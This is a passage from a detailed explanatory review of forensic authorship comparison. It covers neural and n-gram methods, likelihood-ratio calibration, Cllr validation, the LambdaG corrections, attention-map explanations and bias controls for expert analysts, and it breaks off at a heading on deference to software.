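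To look for such effects, Kiefer and colleagues divided their German texts into four periods, then trained on three and tested on the fourth, using only pairs written within three years of each other. They found no consistent loss of performance on texts from 2023 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. The best forum result, an F1 of 0.74, came from those years. But nobody had recorded which texts involved AI, and fan-fiction writers may be unusually hostile to it, as the team pointed out, so perhaps few of the texts had any AI assistance. The test is reassuring about recent writing on that website, but it does not show how well the methods work on text that a chatbot has edited.

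### Messages from real investigations

The closest of these tests to police work is in a master's thesis written at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, *Authorship Attribution in a Forensic Setting* (Hajer, 2024). The thesis used two Dutch collections. One was of real chat messages from the institute's casework, whose contents Hajer was not free to describe. The other was of transcripts of phone calls that the institute had paid volunteers to make.

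Each collection had eight texts from each of 50 people. The study trained the methods on seven texts per person and tested whether they could identify the author of the remaining one, repeating this until every text had been tested. Hajer compared BERT models with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws boundaries between authors. The support vector machine mostly used character n-grams. The baseline was the automated part of the institute's existing method, which counts the 100 most common Dutch words.

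| Method | F1 on casework chats | F1 on phone transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 0.880 | 0.957 |
| Best BERT model | 0.727 | 0.629 |
| 100 common words | 0.427 | 0.547 |

F1 here is roughly the share of texts attributed to the right person, and guessing would score about 0.02. The simple method clearly beat the neural one on both collections, whereas neural models led in the verification tests by Tyo and colleagues. These findings are compatible because each author in Hajer's test was a separate category with only seven training texts, while a verification model learns from every pair in a large collection. Tyo and colleagues also found n-grams ahead on five of seven attribution tests, and BERT ahead on the two with the most words per author.

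Text length had a large effect on performance on the chats. Hajer varied it by requiring at least 5, 10 or 15 messages from a person within two hours. The method that used only character n-grams had an F1 of 0.62 on texts averaging 151 words, 0.85 at 239 words and 0.94 at 294 words. More known writing also helped. At the middle length, F1 rose from 0.69 with four texts per person (three for training) to 0.96 with sixteen. A 120-word threat would be at the short end, where performance was weakest, although forty known emails would help.

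The n-gram method's success partly depended on subject matter. The chats had no topic labels, so Hajer relied on the fact that two people in a conversation usually discuss the same things. In one setup, the software had to attribute one person's half of a conversation after training on data that included their partner's half. It then tended to mistakenly attribute more texts to the partner. Replacing rarer words with hashtags made this mistake less common but also reduced accuracy. With only the 100 most common words visible, F1 on the chats fell from 0.85 to 0.59.

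Most of these scores come from a closed set, since the true author was always one of the 50. Hajer partly addressed this by testing the phone-call systems on transcripts of 50 other speakers who were new to the software. The systems produced misleading evidence against a suspect slightly more often for these speakers than for the original group. The small increase is encouraging, but transcribers had imposed the same spelling and punctuation on every speaker, and the calls had nothing to do with crime.

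### Whose writing do the tests cover?

All the writers in PAN's 2022 test were native English speakers aged 18 to 22, and 45 of the 56 people in the test set were women. The organisers kept the gender balance similar in the training and test data but reported errors by kind of text, not by kind of writer. The scores therefore don't show how often software would wrongly match a 60-year-old man or someone writing in a second language.

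Such differences could affect innocent suspects. People who learned English in the same country may share mistakes, and speakers of a dialect share spellings and turns of phrase. A network trained on few such writers could treat a feature of the group as one person's habit. If so, its false positive rate would be highest when the suspect and the real writer come from the same community, which is common when a threat arises from a local quarrel. Kiefer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out biases against particular groups.

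For 9 of the 50 people in one of Hajer's tests, the evidence from a BERT model was no more useful than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. Each result rested on a single text by that person, so the count of 9 is rough, but it is consistent with the suspicion that errors cluster among certain writers.

### Could varied training close the gap?

The most optimistic evidence comes from Kiefer and colleagues, who trained Gemma on a mixture of reviews, stories, forum posts and cross-genre pairs. This version outperformed models trained specifically for each cross-genre comparison. On pairs of one review and one forum post, it scored 0.77, almost as high as the best score on pairs of forum posts. If the same held for threats, a network trained on enough kinds of writing might need few or no examples of threats.

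The gain from mixed training depended on having a lot of data, however. When the team cut each dataset to 3,640 pairs, it disappeared and cross-genre scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.68. All the texts also came from one website, so even the mixed model was not trained or tested on workplace emails.

A laboratory could instead take a network trained on plentiful text and adapt it to a smaller forensic collection, as AdHominem's developers suggested. Tyo and colleagues tried something similar for attribution, training BERT and AdHominem's network first on fan fiction and then on one of five smaller collections that included news, film reviews and blogs. Starting with fan fiction improved both models' results on four of the five. BERT's accuracy on opinion articles from the *Guardian* newspaper rose from 28% to 61%.

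But on blogs, adaptation lowered the accuracy of AdHominem's network from 57% to 11%. Tyo and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's vocabulary, which was fixed during training on fan fiction and did not suit blogs. The n-gram method was still more accurate than either adapted model on all five collections.

A laboratory could test whether adaptation works for threats or disputed messages, but it would need many more writers than Hajer had. Fifty people, each used once, make only 25 independent different-author pairs. Even if an adapted network made no mistakes on those 25, its false positive rate could be as high as 11% by PCAST's calculation (derived). Getting that upper bound below PCAST's 5% ceiling would take at least 59 such pairs, or 118 writers, with no false matches (derived).

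## How is a similarity score turned into evidence of tested strength?

A laboratory with texts by 118 suitable writers would still have to work out what a network's score means. Suppose LUAR gives the threat and the bookkeeper's emails a cosine similarity of 0.80. To turn this score into a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs to know how often two texts by the same person score about 0.80, and how often texts by two different people do.

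AdHominem's distances have the same drawback. Their scale comes from the training thresholds of 1 and 3. If the developers had chosen 2 and 4, most pairs would have been further apart without any change in the evidence. A likelihood ratio calculated from the verdicts' error rates is only an average, whereas calibration gives each score its own ratio.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration uses the scores of texts by known authors to find out what a new score is worth. Researchers usually do it with logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that forensic scientists first adopted for comparing voices. The analyst works through five steps:

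1. Collect texts by many people other than the suspect, as similar as possible to the questioned and known texts, and clean them in the same way.
2. Pair the texts, so that some pairs have one author and others have two, and label each pair accordingly.
3. Run the system on every pair and record the scores.
4. Fit a line that relates the scores to the labels.
5. Put the score from the case into the equation of that line.

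The equation has only two unknowns, α and β:

log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

The fitting procedure finds the values of α and β that make the labels most probable, given the scores. β stretches or shrinks the scale, and α shifts it up or down. If the fit gave α = −4 and β = 6 (invented figures), a score of 0.80 would give −4 + 6 × 0.80 = 0.8, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10^0.8, or about 6. A score of 0.90 would give a ratio of about 25, and a score of 0.50 would give 0.1, which favours the defence.

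Logistic regression estimates the odds that the same person wrote both texts in a pair, which are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The analyst therefore has to set the prior odds to 1 to 1 during fitting, so that the estimated odds equal the likelihood ratio. If the labelled pairs included nine different-author pairs for every same-author pair and the analyst didn't correct for this, every likelihood ratio would come out about nine times too small.

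Calibration cannot add information that the score lacks. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, point out that voice systems calibrate scores that already reflect similarity and typicality. LUAR and STAR, by contrast, compute a cosine from only the two sets of texts in the case. Two emails might score 0.80 because both are bland, and two others because they share a rare misspelling. Both pairs would get the same calibrated ratio, which would be roughly right on average but too high for the bland pair and too low for the other.

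### Choices that change the ratio

The first two steps depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Barlow and colleagues explain that the calibration texts should reflect the conditions of the case, but that nobody has defined how closely they must match, or in which respects. Threats by known authors are scarce, so an analyst who also requires texts in the dialect of the relevant population may have too few left to fit the line.

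The ratio can also differ systematically depending on how the analyst forms the different-author pairs. In the bookkeeper's case, the analyst could pair the threat with emails by randomly chosen other people (trace-anchoring), pair the bookkeeper's emails with messages by other people (source-anchoring), or leave out both the threat and the bookkeeper's emails and pair only texts by different outsiders. Barlow and colleagues found little research on which method is best for text.

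The effect can be large enough to reverse the result. If the analyst in the invented example had calibrated on emails from a single workplace, where colleagues' messages are similar, the line might have shifted to α = −5. A score of 0.80 would then give a ratio of about 0.6 instead of 6, and the evidence would slightly favour the bookkeeper. An opposing expert is entitled to ask why the analyst chose one set of texts over the other, and the analyst needs test results to answer.

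### Measuring how misleading the ratios are

The usual test result is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. The tester runs the calibrated system on a new set of labelled pairs and gives each likelihood ratio (LR) a penalty:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A same-author pair should get a high ratio, which makes 1/LR small and the penalty close to zero. A different-author pair should get a ratio near zero, which also makes its penalty small. Here is a tiny test with two pairs of each kind:

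| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | 10 | log₂(1.1) = 0.14 |
| Same author | 0.5 | log₂(3) = 1.58 |
| Different authors | 0.1 | log₂(1.1) = 0.14 |
| Different authors | 2 | log₂(3) = 1.58 |

The average penalty is 0.86 for each kind of pair, so Cllr is 0.86. A system that always gave a ratio of 1, and so provided no evidence, would have a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every pair and a Cllr of 1. The system with a Cllr of 0.86 is slightly better than that.

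If the last ratio were 200 instead of 2, its penalty would rise to log₂(201) = 7.65, the average for different-author pairs to 3.89, and Cllr to about 2.4. A court would do better to ignore this system than to believe it. The error rate would be the same, because half of the ratios point the wrong way in both versions. For this reason, *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* rejects error rates as a measure of systems that produce likelihood ratios. Judges and juries understand error rates more easily than Cllr, though, and a laboratory can publish both.

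Testers can split Cllr into two parts. The discrimination loss is the Cllr that would remain if the ratios were rescaled as well as possible using the known answers, without changing their order. The calibration loss is the rest, and it comes from ratios that are too large or too small. A system with a low discrimination loss and a high calibration loss separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs well, but its ratios overstate or understate the strength of the evidence.

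According to Barlow and colleagues, nobody has established what counts as a good Cllr, although everyone agrees that 1 means no information. AdHominem's verdicts give a rough idea of the scale. Replacing each verdict in its developers' test on product reviews with the average likelihood ratio implied by their error rates (5.6 for "same author" and about 0.16 for "different authors") would give a Cllr of about 0.60 (derived).

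### Is there a correct ratio to compare with?

Cllr compares each likelihood ratio with the true authorship of the pair of texts, not with a correct ratio. A sceptic could object that no correct ratio exists, because a likelihood ratio depends on the relevant population, features and statistical model that the analyst chose. Two competent analysts could get ratios of 5 and 50 for the same texts, and no experiment would show which was right. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a likelihood ratio is accurate.

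Testers can check a large group of ratios even if they cannot check one. Barlow and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. Nobody can say whether a 70% chance of rain was correct for one Tuesday, but it should rain on about 70% of the days with that forecast. Similarly, ratios of about 10 should come up ten times as often for same-author pairs as for different-author pairs. If a test with 1,000 pairs of each kind produced such ratios for 200 same-author pairs and 60 different-author pairs, the ratios the system reported as about 10 should have been about 3.

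The sceptic is still right that good calibration cannot settle a single case, such as whether 5 or 50 is the right figure for the bookkeeper. Two forecasters can both be well calibrated and give different chances of rain for the same day, because they use different information. An expert should therefore present the ratio as the output of a particular tested procedure, not as a property of the two texts, and should state the population and data behind it.

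### What happens when the validation doesn't match the case

Specialists in several forensic fields largely agree that a validation test should reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* reports two experiments on what happens when an analyst neglects these requirements.

The researchers imagined a case in which the questioned text was a review of a beauty product and the known text was a review of a film or television programme. They picked these Amazon categories because a language model placed their reviews far apart. Their comparison system, which was not a neural network, counted the 140 most common words and punctuation marks in reviews of 700 to 800 words, calculated a score reflecting both similarity and typicality, and calibrated it by logistic regression. For each combination of topics they used 1,776 same-author and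 1,776 different-author pairs, with separate batches for testing, measuring typicality and calibration.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the whole validation on a particular combination of topics, as a laboratory might if it had no suitable reviews. In the second, they always tested the system on beauty and film reviews but took the typicality and calibration data from other topics.

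| Topics of the paired reviews | Cllr when the whole validation used these topics | Cllr on beauty and film reviews when only the typicality and calibration data used these topics |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, and film or television (the imagined case) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Groceries and mobile phones | 0.66 | 0.93 (derived) |
| Home goods and electronics | 0.53 | 1.29 (derived) |
| Any topics, at random | 0.64 | 0.98 (derived) |

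The middle column shows how a mismatched validation can mislead a court about the quality of the system. A laboratory that validated on home goods and electronics would report a Cllr of 0.53, when the right figure for the case was 0.78. Validating on a random mixture of topics also made the system look better than it was. In another case, the error could just as easily make a useful system look poor.

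The right-hand column shows a worse problem, because the ratios are wrong. The discrimination loss was about 0.74 whichever data the researchers used, so the system sorted the pairs equally well, but the calibration loss rose from 0.04 with matching data to 0.55 with home goods and electronics. Ratios that pointed the wrong way mostly stayed below about 100 to 1 with matching data and became more extreme with mismatched data. Home goods and electronics are similar subjects, so the calibration model probably learned to treat small differences in score as strong evidence, which they weren't when one review was about mascara and the other about a film. An AUC would not have revealed this, since it depends only on how well a system sorts the pairs.

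These experiments used one simple method and one kind of text. A neural network might perform better when the topic changes but far worse when the genre changes, as the sharp drop in the PAN systems' performance on essays and emails suggests. The researchers acknowledge that topic is only one of many influences on writing, and that the field has not yet decided which conditions a validation must reproduce. They expect the list of required conditions to get shorter as systems improve.

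### How many writers are enough?

If every case needs its own validation data, it matters how many writers that data must include. Experiments on 2,160 Amazon reviewers suggest that the number can be fairly small. Researchers randomly drew authors for three separate databases (one for testing, one for typicality and one for calibration) and repeated the draw 50 times for each database size. With 30 to 40 authors in each database, the system performed about as well on average as with 720, and its results began to stabilize across draws. With five authors in each, the Cllr of a system that counted 500 common words varied by more than 100 between draws.

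Almost all of this instability came from calibration. Even with 30 authors per database, the calibration loss differed by 0.16 between the best and worst draws, and a laboratory with one set of texts cannot tell whether its draw is good or bad. The reviews were about 830 words long, and databases of short messages may need more writers because each message carries less information.

Small collections also tend to produce ratios that are too strong to believe. Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, used chat messages from an American archive of conversations between undercover police officers and men later sentenced as paedophiles. Ishihara split the 115 writers into three databases of 38 or 39 people each. By combining three methods, the system reached an excellent Cllr of 0.15 on samples of 1,500 tokens, but some of its ratios were unrealistically large. A test with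 39 people cannot show that a coincidence happens only once in a million. Ishihara therefore tried setting upper and lower limits on the ratios, based on the test results.

Thirty to forty writers may be enough to calibrate a system, but showing that its false positive rate is below PCAST's 5% limit would take at least 118 writers.

### A grammar-based alternative

LUAR, STAR and AdHominem compare the two texts first and leave typicality to a later step, if it is addressed at all. LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues introduced, builds typicality into the score and needs no neural network.

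The software first hides the subject matter by replacing most content words with their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then builds a statistical model of the suspect's grammar from the known texts. The model estimates how probable each word or symbol is, given up to nine before it in the same sentence. The software also builds a set of reference models, each from a random sample of other people's sentences, equal in number to those in the suspect's texts.

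Next, the software compares the probability of each token in the questioned text under the bookkeeper's model and the reference models. If the bookkeeper's model gave "over" a probability of 0.08 after "the N V" and a reference model gave it 0.02, the token would be four times as probable under the bookkeeper's model. The software takes the logarithm of this ratio (0.6 in base 10), averages it over all the reference models, and adds up the results for every token. A positive total favours the bookkeeper as the author, and a negative total favours someone else. An analyst can colour each word by its contribution to show a jury which phrases mattered, which is much harder with a network's 512 numbers.

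Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG against seven other methods on twelve collections of English texts, and it was the most accurate on seven and second on four. On Enron emails, the closest of the twelve to the bookkeeper's, it was right in 91% of 96 problems, against 75% for LUAR and 58% for AdHominem. LUAR did better than LambdaG on film reviews and news articles when the team fine-tuned it on the original texts with the content words left in. But on a collection designed to pair texts on different topics, that version of LUAR was right 61% of the time, against 87% for LambdaG. LambdaG's own developers ran these tests, and the networks were at some disadvantage because the team had only small collections to fine-tune them on and far too little text to train one from scratch.

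LambdaG's score has the form of a likelihood ratio, but it still needs calibration. Before calibration, its Cllr was above 1 on all twelve collections, from 1.6 on Amazon reviews to 18 on academic papers. Many scores fell between 50 and 100 on a scale where 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the suspect wrote the text as if someone else did. Calibration with logistic regression reduced Cllr to between 0.25 and 0.89.

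The method still depends on choosing suitable reference texts, so the team tried all 144 combinations of test and reference collections. Using one kind of review as the reference for another reduced accuracy only slightly. Using academic papers as the reference for chat messages reduced it much more, but Cllr did not exceed 1 after calibration for any combination.

### Can an analyst do without the calibration model?

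In July 2026, Barlow and colleagues, including Nini, proposed replacing LambdaG's calibration model with a simple formula. They suspected the scores were inflated because the software counts every token as new evidence. If a writer uses a favourite phrase ten times, the tenth use gives the analyst much less information than the first but adds just as much to the score.

An impersonator could mislead comparison software by exaggerating a writer's habits. Barlow and colleagues give the example of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife Debbie. He had noticed that she used many semicolons, and he used even more. Software that adds up every semicolon would treat the exaggeration as strong evidence that Debbie wrote the messages.

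The team proposed two corrections. The Square Root Correction divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the questioned text, so that longer texts gain strength more slowly:

corrected score = raw score ÷ √(number of tokens)

The Hapax Correction uses hapaxes, which are words or symbols that occur only once in a text. A text with few hapaxes is repetitive, and its score shrinks more:

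corrected score = raw score × (number of hapaxes ÷ number of tokens)

Suppose the 120-word threat had 120 tokens, 24 of them hapaxes, and a raw score of 10 (invented figures). The Square Root Correction would give 10 ÷ √120 = 0.91, a likelihood ratio of about 8. The Hapax Correction would give 10 × 24/120 = 2, a likelihood ratio of 100. On a text this short, the choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of calibration data.

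The team compared both corrections with logistic regression on fifteen collections, three of them new to LambdaG, at lengths from 100 to 9,500 tokens. The Hapax Correction had a lower Cllr than logistic regression in 45% of tests, with each collection counting equally. In more than half of the tests where it did worse, the gap was under 5%. The Square Root Correction beat logistic regression in only 25% of tests.

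| Collection | Cllr with logistic regression | Cllr with Square Root Correction | Cllr with Hapax Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Enron emails | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Logistic regression performed best with plenty of text, but it sometimes failed badly on two of the new collections, with a Cllr above 1. Its calibration data for those collections came from only 20 email users and 30 Twitter users (derived), which is consistent with the finding that calibration becomes unstable below 30 to 40 authors. The corrections require no fitting, so a shortage of calibration data cannot make them unstable in this way.

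The corrections did worse on text messages, the collection closest in length to the threat. The questioned and known texts had 100 to 500 tokens each, and logistic regression beat both corrections in 80% of the length combinations. With 100 tokens of known writing, the Hapax Correction gave a Cllr above 1, probably because nearly everything in such a short text occurs only once or twice. The bookkeeper's forty emails would provide enough known writing to avoid this problem.

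Barlow and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical proof of why the corrections work, and they tested only English. They had also examined the raw scores on twelve of the fifteen collections before proposing the formulas, so those twelve are a weaker test than the three new ones. The proposal saves less work than it first seems to, because an analyst still has to validate the corrected ratios on texts that resemble the case. It removes the need for one of several sets of data:

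| System | Text needed to build it | Reference texts by other people | Labelled pairs for calibration | Labelled pairs for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdHominem, LUAR or STAR | Very large collections, usually gathered by the developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| LambdaG with logistic regression | Only the suspect's known texts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LambdaG with a correction | Only the suspect's known texts | Yes | No | Yes |

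A laboratory that downloads a trained network therefore needs about as much case-specific data as one that uses LambdaG with logistic regression. Fine-tuning the network on the right kind of text would require more data.

### What a validation report should document

Forensic linguists have no agreed validation protocol, so the closest model comes from voice comparison, where thirteen specialists, including statisticians, practitioners and legal experts, published the 2021 consensus. It covers only systems that use data and statistical models to produce numerical likelihood ratios, and it offers recommendations, not a formal standard. Pressure for validation is growing. In the UK, according to *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, the Forensic Science Regulator set an October 2026 deadline for the main forensic disciplines to use likelihood ratios.

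Morrison and colleagues start with the question the expert is answering. The report should state the two competing hypotheses and the relevant population, because a court cannot interpret the answer without knowing the question. For the bookkeeper, the population might be everyone who has worked for the charity, or everyone with a grievance against its manager, and these populations could give different likelihood ratios.

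The report should then describe the conditions of both texts and show that the test pairs share them. In the charity's case, each pair should consist of one short, hostile message and a set of about forty polite work emails, written either by the same person or by someone else. Grant similarly argues that forensic linguists should validate protocols for answering the questions that arise in cases, not systems in general. The protocol includes whether the analyst joins the emails together or compares them one at a time, and how the analyst removes signatures and quoted replies.

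Writers in the validation data must not appear in the training or calibration data. When writers are scarce, the consensus allows cross-validation, in which the analyst refits the calibration line for each test pair after removing every score that involves either writer in that pair. Morrison and colleagues accept that judging whether the data resemble the case closely enough is subjective. They want the expert to tell the court this and to describe the data fully enough for a second expert to disagree. PCAST went further and called for independent testers.

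The results should include Cllr and a Tippett plot, which shows how many same-author and different-author pairs received ratios above or below each value. The plot can show that all the ratios are too high, or too extreme, even when Cllr is below 1. It also helps the analyst check the ratio in the case. If the test ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the bookkeeper's texts produced 10,000, the analyst should suspect a mistake, such as calibration data from the wrong population.

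Morrison and colleagues argue that the only pass mark with a logical basis is a Cllr of 1, because any well-calibrated system with a lower Cllr provides some useful information. A weak system will mostly give likelihood ratios close to 1, but weak evidence can be combined. Three independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 3 give a combined ratio of 27, which would be lost if a judge excluded each piece for being weak.

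The argument is sound for a well-calibrated system, but a small test may not establish that a system is well calibrated. A test that gave a Cllr of 0.95 with 30 writers could easily have given 1.05 with 30 others. A laboratory could therefore reasonably require a lower Cllr, as long as it records the limit before it sees the results.

The report should also identify the exact version of the software. According to Morrison and colleagues, a system's measured performance depends on the system's properties, including its calibration model, and on the validation data. A retrained network, or the same network with a new calibration line, therefore needs a new test. A chatbot that its owner updates without notice is unsuitable for this reason alone. Because LUAR draws passages at random, the laboratory should also fix the number of runs and how it combines their results.

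Laboratories can validate a system in advance under conditions they expect to meet often, then decide whether a new case is similar enough to rely on an existing validation report. If it isn't, they have to collect new data and run a new validation. Morrison and colleagues recommend that an analyst who cannot do this should stop without running the system on the texts from the case.

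## What can expert supervision add, and where can it fail?

Validation measures how well a procedure works on texts like those in the case. A person still has to decide which texts are comparable, run the software and explain the result to a court. Boenninghoff and colleagues thought that neural networks could not withstand scrutiny in court unless people could also see how a system reached its conclusion, so they designed AdHominem to produce a coloured map of each text.

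### What an attention map shows

To draw the map, the team multiplied each word's attention weight by the weight of its sentence. For example, a word with 30% of its sentence's weight, in a sentence with 20% of the review's weight, gets 6%. The map shows the words with the highest results in red.

If the weights reflect real features of the writing, separately trained copies of the network should assign similar ones. The team compared one of its five training runs with the other four, using a coefficient that measures how consistently two runs rank pairs of words in a review in the same order. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The team found a high degree of agreement, which was statistically significant in every case. However, even a coefficient of about 0.1 would be significant in a review of average length (derived). The five copies also shared a design and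 much of their training data, so they could just as easily have learned the same misleading patterns.

The team then examined 100 randomly chosen comparisons, concentrating on the words with high weights. Many were features a forensic linguist would list by hand, such as missing capitals, strings of exclamation marks, "ripoff" as one word, the British spelling "favourite" and slang like "thingamajig". The network also gave high weights to several misspellings of "definitely", although most were too rare to be in its vocabulary. An expert could check how common such features are among other writers.

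Less reassuringly, the same analysis found that the network often gave high weights to nouns, verbs and adjectives related to the subject of the review, and frequently marked the last sentence. In the bookkeeper's emails, the last sentence might be standard wording about payment terms. When the network marked a whole sentence, the team could not tell which feature of it mattered. Because the team started from the highlighted words, it also could not tell how many useful features the network had missed. Boenninghoff and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the resources for a full quantitative study of the explanations.

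### Does attention explain the verdict?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a network does. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention Is Not Explanation* that they often do not, because very different weights could produce almost the same output and a network's own weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that the replacement weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, whereas a network calculates its weights using parameters learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, since attention weights can give a plausible account of a verdict without giving the only possible one.

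A court needs more than a plausible account, because an innocent suspect may want to know which features led to the accusation. AdHominem's own edit tests suggest that the map cannot show this. Correcting "cuz" and "w/" in one review barely changed the distance, while replacing a single ampersand in the much shorter microwave review reversed a correct verdict. Yet the map changed in the same way both times, with the edited words losing their highlighting.

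The team blamed the length of the shorter pair, which gave the network little to rely on except the ampersands. It also noted that anyone could avoid detection with such a simple change.

Editing the text is therefore a better check than reading the map. An expert could edit each highlighted feature of the threat in turn and record how much the distance changes. If writing "Friday" instead of "friday" reversed the result, the court should hear about it. But this check can miss features that matter only in combination, and a network may respond oddly to an edited text that nobody would naturally write.

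### Newer ways to explain a verdict

*Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025), a survey, reports that few researchers have worked on explaining authorship verdicts. It describes CAVE, a model that writes a separate short explanation for each kind of feature, such as punctuation or sentence structure. Each explanation has its own label, so a user can check whether the labels agree with the final verdict. This check catches contradictions, but a consistent explanation can still be false. Zeng and colleagues object that the reasons a language model gives for an authorship verdict do not represent how it reached that verdict.

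Their own system calculates a similarity score from more than 600 countable features, mostly grammatical. A neural network then predicts the error in that score, and the system corrects for it. On Reddit comments, the features alone had an AUC of 0.63, the corrected system 0.80 and a fine-tuned version of LUAR 0.84. The explainable system was nearly as accurate as LUAR, but most of its improvement over guessing came from the neural network's correction, which people cannot interpret.

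Zeng and colleagues also measure how much of each verdict the readable features account for. For a "same author" verdict, the formula is:

share = (1 + feature score) ÷ (1 + feature score + size of the correction)

In one example, the features of two stories by one writer gave a score of 0.20. This was below the threshold of 0.5, so the features alone would have given the wrong answer, "different authors". The network added 0.82, which raised the total to 1.02 and corrected the answer. The features' share was still 1.20 ÷ 2.02, or 59%. An expert who said in court that the features explained 59% of the verdict would mislead the jury. The average share on the Reddit comments was 65%, and it needs the same caution.

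Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *IXAM*, tested whether explanations help people notice when software is wrong. Three graduate students with experience of language technology each reviewed ten problems in which a neural model had picked one of three candidates as the author of a text, and judged whether the model was right. For five problems, the students got fixed descriptions of each author's style. For the other five, they used an interactive tool that maps authors by similarity and highlights shared features in their texts.

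| Explanation | Correct judgements about the model (derived) | Average confidence when the model was right (derived) | Average confidence when the model was wrong (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed descriptions | 13 of 15 | 4.2 out of 5 | 4.3 out of 5 |
| Interactive tool | 13 of 15 | 4.9 out of 5 | 3.2 out of 5 |

With the fixed descriptions, the students were as confident when the model was wrong as when it was right. The interactive tool made their confidence more appropriate but did not make their judgements more accurate. Three students are far too few to settle the matter, and they always used the interactive tool second, after a demonstration by one of its developers. Alshomary and colleagues warn that the tool's explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

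### How accurate are the experts?

Supervision makes most sense if the supervisor can recognise a wrong answer. Solan (2013), in *Intuition versus Algorithm*, imagines two expert witnesses. Lucy is a computational linguist whose program was right 88% of the time in her laboratory. Lacy is a consultant who compares documents on 36 markers of style and usually convinces the court. Solan concludes that "we have no idea which expert does a better job", because Lacy might accept only easy cases and be right more often than Lucy, or she might owe her success to charisma.

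Solan noted in 2013 that forensic linguists did not undergo proficiency testing. In 2022, Grant wrote that the field still seemed uninterested in proper validation studies, or resistant to them. Since then, no blind test of practising forensic linguists on authorship problems seems to have been published, nor does any test of linguists working with software. It is therefore unknown whether a linguist's supervision lowers a system's error rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

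The indirect evidence is mixed. *Towards a cognitive forensic stylistics* (Voice, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long history of criticism of stylistic analysis. In one American lawsuit, the linguist Edward Finegan objected that features other experts had treated as personal style were typical of that kind of document. Carole Chaski, who favours computational methods, concluded from her own studies that stylistic analysis was very inaccurate on texts with known authors. Voice and colleagues reply that such critics sometimes attack a caricature, but accept that linguists need to show their analyses are replicable.

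They tested one part of this, using 21 of about 60 racist letters that one person sent between 2007 and 2009. The writer used many adjectives for hated groups and politicians but described allies plainly. Independent coders classified how detailed these descriptions were, and reached consistent results only after several rounds of work on the definitions. Linguists can evidently agree on a fairly subtle feature if they define it carefully enough. The test could not show whether the feature identifies a writer, because one person wrote all the letters.

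People who are not linguists can be poor at identifying authors even in a field they know well. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), active machine-learning researchers saw the titles and abstracts of five papers each and ranked possible authors. They put the true author first 11% of the time, but their average confidence was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had little evidence of style to work with, so the result is better evidence of overconfidence than of what a trained linguist could do with forty emails.

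Software has become good at some related tasks. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 32% of the stories and 46% of the academic papers for which it gave an answer. This does not show that it would beat a linguist at comparing emails, because a model may have seen other work by a published author but is unlikely to have seen private documents such as a bookkeeper's invoices.

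An FBI-funded study of handwriting examiners, described in Scientific American, offers a model for testing expert supervision. In the study, 86 examiners each made 100 comparisons of writing by 230 people. The same person had written both documents in 44 of the comparisons, and different people had written them in the other 56. A tenth of the comparisons were unannounced repeats, which tested whether examiners gave the same answer twice. A test of authorship comparison could give the same problems to linguists alone, to software alone and to linguists using the software. Only the difference between the last two results would measure what supervision adds.

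### Keeping the story from the analyst

Case information can bias even a skilled linguist. In August 2004, London's anti-terrorism police phoned Grant to say that they had arrested a high-value terrorist, Dhiren Barot, and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove that he had written a certain document. Grant and a small team did the analysis at police headquarters. Barot later pleaded guilty, but Grant now believes that the analysis was compromised before it began, and he counts the desire to help as a separate bias.

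A fingerprint examiner can usually work without knowing anything about the crime, but a linguist has to read the threat and learns much about the crime from it. To address this, Grant proposes limiting what the analyst knows and controlling the order in which they learn it. One linguist, the case manager, deals with the police or lawyers, decides whether the case is feasible and gathers the texts. Another, the case analyst, does the comparison and ideally does not know which side is paying.

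The analyst sees the known texts first, because they usually reveal less about the case, and lists the features that distinguish the candidate authors. The team then locks the list. If there are enough known texts, the manager holds some back and checks whether the analyst can attribute them correctly. The analyst sees the questioned text only after these steps. This order prevents an analyst from noticing "alot" in a threatening message and then searching a suspect's emails for it. Grant had worked on about twenty cases this way by 2022.

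In the charity's case, the manager could give the analyst emails by the bookkeeper and several other former employees, labelled only with letters, and leave out any that mention the dismissal. The analyst would not know which set belonged to the suspect. The same order works for software if the team fixes every setting before anyone runs the system on the threat. Grant cites work by Shlomo Argamon showing that computational analyses also depend on many human decisions, each of which can introduce bias.

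The manager is the weak point, because they know the full background of the case and choose the comparison texts, and that choice can by itself reverse a likelihood ratio. The manager should therefore record the choice and the reasons for it before anyone sees a score. The arrangement also needs at least two people, which Grant acknowledges would be a big change for a field of sole practitioners.

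### Deference to software

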